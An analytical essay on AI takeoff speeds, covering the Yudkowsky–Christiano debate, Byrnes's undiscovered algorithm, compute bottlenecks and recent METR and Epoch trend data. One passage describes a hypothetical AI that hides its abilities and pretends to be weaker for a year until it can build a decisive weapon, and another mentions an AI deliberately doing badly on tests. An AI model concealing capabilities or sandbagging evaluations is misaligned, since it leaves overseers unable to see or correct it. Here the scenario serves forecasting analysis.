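Yudkowsky's main example of a small change with a huge effect is human evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase brought mathematics and spacecraft. The step from chimpanzees to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared. Scott Alexander calculates that the same fraction of AI's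 history since 1955 is about one year, though he calls this conversion forced.

Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales jump when it finally opens one. AI developers want useful systems, so they should notice such an omission early, while the rest of the system is still weak.

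This explains why the human leap could have been abrupt without implying that AI progress must be. Yudkowsky replies that the leap is still evidence about which minds are possible. He argues that a fairly small number of genetic changes produced a brain that could master many unfamiliar subjects at once, so there is at least one small change that has a very large effect. Christiano has to assume that developers will find a weak version of such a change first.

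In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that Christiano's answer depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Ngo gave this a 50 per cent chance. The second is that people will keep finding and pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he gave 30 per cent. One reader pointed out that the chance of both holding is only 15 per cent if the claims are independent, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that an argument several rebuttals removed from the original question leaves out most of what matters to it.

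For the first claim, the issue is why other animals have so little culture. Ngo considers three explanations:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution did not directly select for cultural skills | 45% | Developers who aim at usefulness could avoid the jump |
| Culture is of little use until other mental skills are good enough | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers aim at it |
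| Cultural skills are too complex without those other skills | 15% | Some abilities could become easy to add once others exist |

Ngo's evidence for the second explanation is that culture depends on accurate copying. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about twenty, and at 99 per cent about a hundred. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture worthwhile within a short period of evolution. This is a good reason to expect a steep rise, though still a continuous one. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to groups sharing innovations than to individual intelligence, in which case the leap is weaker evidence about individual minds.

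On the second claim, Ngo notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also argues that developers resemble evolution more than they may think. They set a goal and let an automatic training process shape the network, whose inner workings they barely understand. If they cannot specify the ability they want, they may train the network on whatever is easy to measure and hope that it generalises, as the language model GPT-3 did. An important ability could then arise as a by-product of training, as the ability to do science did in human evolution.

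One reader objected that what developers select for matters more than how skillfully they search. Even if they searched as blindly as evolution, they would keep whichever system was most useful, so usefulness should rise gradually. That follows only if there are slightly more useful systems to find at each step, which is the point in dispute. Ngo offers a better reason to expect such systems. An AI can be valuable before it has every skill because people can make up for the ones it lacks, whereas an animal has to manage everything its survival requires.

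Ngo later drew a different lesson from the same history in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He points out that AI systems learn from human language and culture from the start, so culture will not bring later systems the large gain it brought humans. This removes one possible source of a jump but could enlarge another. If language models lack some way of learning or planning, the first system that has it could draw on all of humanity's written knowledge at once, instead of spending thousands of years building it up.

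### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the missing piece is a different kind of learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that this kind of algorithm will replace them. He bases his claim that one exists on the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is made up of about 100 million similar units. The genome is small, so the algorithm it specifies must be fairly simple. People have used that same algorithm to learn to farm, do physics and run companies, and nobody yet knows how it works.

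| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Time until researchers find the algorithm | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Research needed to go from clearly relevant to superintelligent | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one consumer graphics chip |

By comparison, he says, the *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years of research for the same gain in capability. He bases these guesses on how he thinks the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. For a long time language models would be better at everything it could do, and few people would care about it. Once it could reach human-level understanding, little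 would stop it from going further, because developers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster and copy it.

On this account, progress would be sudden because the remaining problems would be easy, even without recursive self-improvement or more effort. Byrnes also expects no commercial use before the jump, because training would be cheap enough that developers would not need early revenue, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers.

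He challenges those who expect a gradual rise to name an obstacle that would let the new system do impressive things but keep it well short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes poor computing efficiency. The first version that works might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and researchers would need time to close that gap. Meanwhile, companies would run the inefficient version on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with language models, and it would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single graphics chip.

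Greenblatt also uses AlphaZero to estimate how wide the human range is. He measures skill in standard deviations among human Go players and estimates that each tenfold increase in computation added two to four standard deviations. On that basis, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That would take 1.4 to 2.3 years if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, his illustrative figure for recent growth. He expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when AI matches top human experts. The same distance would then need roughly 38,000 times as much computation, or more than four years of growth. These estimates come mostly from one board game, but they show that a system can learn from scratch and still take a long time to pass through the human range.

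Another reader argued that evolution works by small changes, each of which must help the animal. If the brain depends on 20 innovations, each was useful when it appeared, and an AI with only some of them should be useful too. A third reader disagreed, because researchers may copy the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes adds that a partial copy of the brain might well work without doing anything that language models cannot already do.

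In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm of language models has become only about ten times as efficient since 2018, apart from the adoption of the transformer and one later correction to how developers balanced model size against data. If so, researchers who have the right basic method quickly get close to the best it can do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the main innovations they tested at small scale accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

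Byrnes calls this weak evidence, and the rest of the history is evidence against a jump. Greenblatt notes that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to current systems took many years of research. Better data, longer inputs and training in reasoning all came after the transformer. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would depend much less on data and large amounts of computing, so it would not need the same slow work, though nobody can check this until such a system exists.

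A more basic objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom lie undiscovered for years and then suddenly bring new abilities, but he names a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. In 2025 he could also cite the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved despite a $1 million prize, which shows that a large reward does not guarantee an early discovery. Byrnes also predicts that the present kind of AI will help find the new algorithm only as a search engine or a code library would. If current AI instead finds it largely by itself, AI will already have changed the world a great deal by then.

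### New designs and smooth performance

People who expect a missing piece often argue that no series of small adjustments could turn a language model into the kind of system they have in mind. Even if they are right that it needs an entirely new design, the best available performance could still rise smoothly. As with MOSFET transistors, people may tinker with a new approach until it is slightly better than the old one, and buyers may adopt it only then.

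Performance can also jump when the design barely changes, as Yudkowsky says it did with both AlphaGo and the human brain. So a forecast of a jump needs a reason to expect one, beyond the claim that language models are a dead end. Byrnes's reason is that the tinkering will happen on small, obscure systems and will end only when the algorithm is nearly complete.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues against expecting a jump. He predicts that companies will keep scaling up language models for as long as this works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and progress will resume from the same level at about the same rate. This is reasonable if a new method needs a lot of computing power to match language models, since companies will then switch to it when the two perform about equally well.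 It is less convincing if the method gets far more out of the same chips, because its first large training run could then land well above the old curve.

### The last of ten steps

The weak-link formula supports gradual progress while several bottlenecks remain, but it also allows a late surge. Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps that people must do one after another, and machines do a step 1,000 times as fast once they take it over. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

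10 / (steps still done by people + automated steps / 1,000)

With five steps automated, the factor is 10/5.005, or about 2. With nine, it is 9.9. Automating the tenth raises it to 1,000, another hundredfold gain. Someone who had seen only the first nine steps automated might reasonably conclude that automation has modest effects.

Christiano's reply is that, by the time people leave a process completely, he expects them to be adding only a little to its output, so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. He could be right about the same ten steps. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a company hands over a step when a machine only just matches a person, so the gain comes later, as the machine gets faster.

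| Who does the tenth step | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| A person, or a machine at human speed | 9.9× |
| A machine 10 times as fast | 92× |
| A machine 100 times as fast | 526× |
| A machine 1,000 times as fast | 1,000× |

This is a steep climb rather than a jump. Doubling the machine's speed on the last step from 1× to 2× raises the whole project's speedup from 9.9× to 19.6×, and smaller improvements bring smaller gains. How long the climb takes depends on how quickly that machine improves. If it became ten times as fast each year, the climb would take three years. If it did so each week, the climb would take three weeks, and outsiders would hardly care that the gains were continuous.

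Automating the last step would bring a jump only if the AI were already very fast at it before it was good enough to use. This could happen if speed were easier to achieve than reliability. For example, an AI might choose research projects in seconds but choose so badly that a company would keep people in charge until its judgement met some standard. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to Christiano's reply, saying that it poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go.

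A jump would also require partial use to be impossible or forbidden. If people could check one case in ten and leave the rest to the machine, the project would run at about 91× before they stopped checking altogether. A company that checked every case and then stopped all checks on the same day would go from 9.9× to 1,000× with no change in the technology. Christiano similarly thinks a very sudden takeoff is likely if people are unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then change their minds.

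A jump would happen only if no other bottleneck remained once the supposed last one was removed. If the project also included an eleventh step, a tenth as long as each of the others, that no machine could speed up, the total gain would stop at about 92×. That step would be easy to overlook at the start, when it took 1 per cent of the time. Finally, the same step would have to be the last bottleneck in nearly every project. If a hundred research projects each lost their final bottleneck at a different time, their combined progress would rise far more evenly than that of any one project.

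### Chips that a new method could use at once

A discovery can have a larger immediate effect if the resources to exploit it already exist. Forecasters call these unused resources an overhang. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who assemble a working mind and then make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many chips. Byrnes thinks the world may already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems by the time someone finds his algorithm.

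The size of the jump depends on how much computing power people have used on the method before they realise its value. Suppose researchers discover it on 10 chips and a company then gives it 100,000. That ten-thousandfold increase equals about 3.7 years of growth in effective compute at the illustrative recent pace. If researchers could recognise the method's value only in experiments on 50,000 chips, only a doubling would remain once it worked. AI Impacts raises the same objection to the idea that larger artificial brains will suddenly bring outsized gains. If adding hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, developers will already have added a lot by the time they reach any given level of capability.

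Past methods took time to scale. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to building up computing power. Companies would not need to repeat that buildup for a new method, so one reason for past gradual progress has weakened. They would still have to adapt their software and complete the training runs.

Ngo asked whether computing power can substitute for insight or makes each insight more valuable. If it can substitute, steady growth in computing power makes progress smoother even when ideas arrive irregularly. But if it makes insights more valuable, an idea that comes late brings a bigger jump, because more computing power is available to use with it. He guessed that AI had moved towards the second case as researchers relied less on hand-written knowledge.

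Later evidence supports that guess. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose advantage grows with scale. For example, a method might be 5 times as efficient as its rivals at today's scale and 50 times as efficient at the scale of seven years from now. If researchers found it today, it would bring the equivalent of eight months of progress at once, and the rest would arrive gradually as training runs grow. If they found it seven years from now, it would bring 19 months of progress at once, which is a substantial jump but far smaller than the one Byrnes expects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* warns that such methods can support arguments for or against a software-only intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

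### Gains that outsiders see late

Progress can be smooth inside a company but look like a jump to everyone else. Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly, with the size of each visible step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release. Suppose a company's best internal ECI score rises by 28 points a year, twice the recent public rate, but the company releases nothing for 18 months. Its next release would add 42 points at once, equal to three years of progress at the recent public rate.

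Regulation can hide progress too. Yudkowsky argues that designing a vaccine takes about a day and approval takes most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects economic growth to look ordinary until an AI is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. If he is right, Christiano's test based on world output could miss years of steady improvement in AI.

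An AI might also hide its abilities. Yudkowsky compares a system that can conceal 95 per cent of what it is doing with one that can conceal everything. If both want to do something their developers would prevent, the first has reason to wait and the second to act, so a small gain in ability brings a complete change in behaviour. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which an AI's IQ doubles every six months. When its IQ reaches 200, it judges that it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon, so it spends a year pretending to be weaker than it is. Its developers see no progress and then a catastrophe, although its ability never jumped.

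Better measurement would remove some of these surprises. With regular tests of unreleased models, anyone who saw the results could follow a company's internal progress and tell whether an apparent leap had been building up for months. The tests would help much less if an AI deliberately did badly on them, or if a small group made the advance and nobody thought its work worth testing.

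## Whether scarce computing power would hold back automated research

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A software-only intelligence explosion would multiply research labour thousands of times while the compute available for experiments stayed the same. Progress could become far faster if extra thought can make each experiment more useful, but if most ideas need a large training run to test, most of the new AI researchers would be waiting for results.

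Whether scarce computing power would hold back automated AI research depends on how easily labour can substitute for it, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. As in other weak-link models, a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of research only if σ is below 1.

### What companies' spending shows

The first estimate of σ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They use the growth equation given earlier but combine labour and experiment compute into research effort with a weak-link formula. What an explosion on fixed chips requires then depends on σ:

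| σ | Condition for a software-only intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Returns to research, r, are above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. But then a fixed staff of human researchers could already cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A σ below 1 would therefore make a software-only explosion unlikely.

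They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. For each company and year they estimated headcount, pay, the rental price of computing power and the amount used for experiments. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use more computing power per researcher as chips get cheaper relative to pay. The value of σ determines how much more:

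ln(experiment compute / researchers) = σ × ln(pay / price of computing power) + constant

If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing power, experiment compute per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ. Fitting this relationship to the data gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power substitute well for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different unit. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the leading models grow. This version therefore counts experiments near the size of the leading model, dividing experiment compute by the compute used for training. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

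The same purchases can give different values of σ depending on the unit used to measure computing power, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, calculations become ten times cheaper, and leading models take 100 times as many calculations to train. A company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much computing power. If the unit is a calculation, a tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold rise in use, so σ is 2. If the unit is a frontier-sized experiment, the price has risen tenfold but each researcher runs as many as before, so σ is 0.

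Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right unit. But the data for the frontier-experiment version are worse. They had no record of experiment compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for experiments as for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance.

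Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

In Whitfill and Wu's other checks, the frontier-experiment version gave values between −0.77 and 0.13. The computing-power version mostly gave values between 1.5 and 2.8, but it gave 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently, which is close enough to 1 to leave open whether there is a cap even in this version. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which a year later called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

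### Davidson's reply

Earlier critics had to take their values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and argued that, at that value, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by working out the maximum speed of research on fixed chips for each value of σ. He assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight today. The table applies his formula with equal weights, except in the last column, where computing power has two-thirds of the weight.

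| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, computing power weighted two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 1,024× | 58× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no cap | no cap |

Davidson finds a top speed below 10 implausible and doubts any below about 30. With unlimited thought, researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every piece of software. He therefore expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1, in which case computing power would hardly limit research until research had already sped up a great deal.

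This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it is sensitive to the weight given to computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives two-thirds as its central estimate of computing power's share of research spending. With that weight, a σ of 0.83 caps research at 7.6 times its present speed, which is below the level Davidson finds implausible.

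His case against borrowing σ from manufacturing is stronger. Those estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

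Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This does not help if experiments must stay close to the size of the leading model, because better algorithms make that model more capable too. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer frontier-sized experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power.

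That history is less decisive than it looks, because each leading company may still be running about as many such experiments as before. A company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size, for half the model's cost.

Even if σ is 1 and research speed has no cap, there might not be an explosion. If labour has only a third of the weight, an explosion requires r to be above 3 instead of above 1. After dividing by 3 to adjust for this, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimates for the other kinds of AI software they studied also fall below 1. Research could still become much faster, since 1,000 times the labour would speed it up tenfold, but the acceleration would not sustain itself. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training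 compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Researchers who think ten times slower

Greenblatt and Lifland make a more intuitive argument against a low cap in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with as much computing power as today's leading AI companies but fewer researchers and less time. In another version, a company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its staff think ten times more slowly, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee.

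Such a company would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, a company whose staff think ten times faster, and are all as good as OpenAI's best, should progress perhaps ten times faster or more. It would be a strange coincidence if extra ability stopped helping at exactly the level of today's researchers.

In the weak-link formula, slowing staff down changes progress by a larger factor than speeding them up by the same multiple. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing power, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes progress only 1.8 times faster. Companies' own spending choices may explain why they are in this position, since they should balance staff and chips near the point where adding more of only one begins to help less. High salaries and researchers' requests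 for more chips are both consistent with this.

The imaginary company would also be slow partly because today's research methods suit today's mix of people and chips. It would eventually develop methods that needed less thought and more computing power, such as automated searches through many designs. A company with extremely fast researchers would at first have the opposite problem, because today's methods would use too much computing power and too little thought for its mix, but it could probably adapt sooner.

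The history of the field is better evidence against a low σ. Greenblatt estimates that the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown far less. If the two substituted poorly, labour should by now be so scarce relative to computing power that more chips would be almost worthless, but companies still pay heavily for both. This is strong evidence against a low σ for raw computing power, but much weaker evidence against a low σ for frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

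### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if they reveal which methods will work well in large models. Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence on this from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2017's models gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times.

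For training runs at the scale of 2023, they estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Correctly balancing model size against the amount of data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all the other innovations they counted multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

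These figures are extrapolated a very long way from tiny models, so a small error in the slope would change them a lot. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and did not test better training data. But if the pattern is right, much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from running a few good ideas on more and more chips. Using an earlier version of the results, Forethought estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that slower progress came from the transformer.

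Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most pessimistic reading with a simple formula:

capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. If T stays at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers might then invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

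Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic reading. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some university laboratories do today. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could do the same.

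That stock would also be enormous by past standards, and Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new algorithms worth finding. If an explosion began after training runs had grown from 10²⁷ to 10³² calculations, many methods might still be undiscovered. Past gains at small scale are weak evidence of how many there would be.

The computing power needed to find such methods may be the larger obstacle. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. This supports the frontier-experiment version of σ. But the transformer is a partial exception, because Gundlach and colleagues could see in very small models that it had an advantage and that the advantage grew with scale. AI researchers who could reliably predict large-scale results from such trends would need far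 fewer large experiments.

### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects other losses besides a shortage of chips. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, he accepts that AI now does much of the work of building AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. He gives three reasons:

- AI is good at improving one measurable score, whereas leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. In later stages of training, Lambert thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities.
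- Extra AI agents bring diminishing returns, because copies of similar models propose similar solutions. A researcher may gain a lot from running three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them each day.
- People will still decide which projects get chips. Companies may let AI spend less than $1 million of computing power a day on small improvements, but are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth.

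The main weakness in Lambert's argument is that much of the friction he describes comes from human supervision. A limit on how many tasks a person can assign is weak evidence about a company where AI assigns the tasks. Lambert expects AI managers to meet the same limit soon, but does not explain why. He also does not estimate the size of any of the losses, and he calls the struggle over resources a minor drag. Even large losses could leave progress much faster than it is today.

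His point about diminishing returns has some experimental support. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The test covers one narrow task, and better agents might level off later.

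Lambert's earlier forecast was too cautious in one respect. In April 2025, he predicted in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI would not cause "seismic shifts in the nature of certain domains", and gave software as an example. Eleven months later, he wrote that AI tools were abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs. This is a reason to be wary of his judgment of how much friction there is, though it does not refute his argument about the loop.

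### How quickly the supply of chips can grow

The stock of chips would keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by 10 per cent in a month, 80 per cent in six months and elevenfold in two years. New chips would therefore do little to relieve a shortage during an explosion that lasted six months, but would help a great deal during one that lasted several years.

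Higher demand could not quickly raise that rate by much. Chips need memory, electricity and buildings to house them, and new factories and power stations usually take years to build. Local opposition can also delay construction. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancellations over the past three years add up to $85 billion.

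A company could run more experiments by reassigning chips it already has. But final training runs took an estimated 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At that share, stopping them all would allow only 11 per cent more experiments. Taking chips away from customers could free more, but would reduce the revenue that pays for new ones.

Running AI researchers takes chips, as their experiments do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it may still be small. Even so, a company would be unlikely to shift compute this way if it already had far more research labour than its experiments could use.

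### An experiment on research budgets

Researchers cannot determine σ from spending records, because companies choose their staff, chips and model sizes together. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. Such a trial could also help separate the effect of AI labour from that of growing experiment compute, which is another possible explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up.

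A cheaper proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Changes that small would reveal little, as the same formula with equal weights shows:

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | A hundredth of the computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | 1/100 of the progress |
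| 0.5 | 1.33× | 2× | 1/50 |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 6× | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× | 1/10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 35× | about 1/3 |

A survey could detect a σ near zero, but no manager could reliably tell a gain of 1.40 from one of 1.47. A hundredfold change in computing power or labour would make the possibilities easy to distinguish. Cutting some teams' computing budgets that much would cost little, and AI agents make it practical to increase labour by a similar amount.

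The trial would have to last long enough for teams to adapt to their new budgets, since σ may be higher once they do. It would also have to test whether the teams' discoveries still helped in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would fully resolve the dispute, partly because that test requires a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

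## Whether the capability curve has already steepened

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the capability curve should have become steeper. By most measures it steepened in 2024 and again since late 2025. The 2024 change came as companies began training models to reason at length before they answer. The later change is clearest at Anthropic, and forecasters disagree about how much of it AI caused.

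### The time horizon

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the time the horizon took to double on each set of tasks:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

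A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

Some of the steepening comes from the choice of tasks. Two versions of GPT-4 have horizons 35 and 57 per cent shorter on the new tasks than on the old ones, while GPT-5's is 55 per cent longer, which makes the trend steeper. But the doubling time also falls to 109 days on the old tasks, so the new tasks cannot account for all of the change. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which suggests that the pace rose over a couple of years rather than on a single date.

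The faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. The paper therefore predicts that the seven-month doubling time will return in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. On this account, the old rate was not a ceiling, because developers exceeded it for two years without raising their spending on computing power any faster than before.

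One reader of the post noticed that the 80 per cent horizon seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, while the 50 per cent horizon kept accelerating. The two had previously risen together, so measurement error may have inflated some of the recent 50 per cent figures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each capability measure and checking how well they predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast.

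The higher starting point looks like a jump, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The evidence against a single constant slope since 2023 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a discontinuity.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests as an explanation that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, though it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models to compare against. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a program can check the answers.

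The ECI's November 2026 records show no sign of a slowdown. GPT-5, which defines a score of 150, came out in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 fifteen months later. That is about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's September estimate of 14. At 14 points a year from GPT-5, the record would have been about 168, and 174 would have come roughly five months later than it did. This comparison uses only two models, and an error of three points in the gap between their scores would put the rate anywhere from 17 to 21 points a year. OpenAI roughly tied the record within days, so the result does not depend on one company.

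### Tests that models have nearly solved

A test stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. In the ECI's equation, with α set to 1, a rise in a benchmark score from 50 to 52.5 per cent implies a capability gain of 0.1 units, while a rise from 95 to 97.5 per cent implies a gain of 0.7, more than the frontier usually gains in a year. A few lucky answers near the top of a benchmark can therefore look like many months of progress. Combining benchmarks reduces this problem only while some of them remain hard.

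METR's time horizons have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 followed only two and a half months later. Its horizon was 12 hours, but the interval around that figure runs from almost no improvement to nearly four doublings. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

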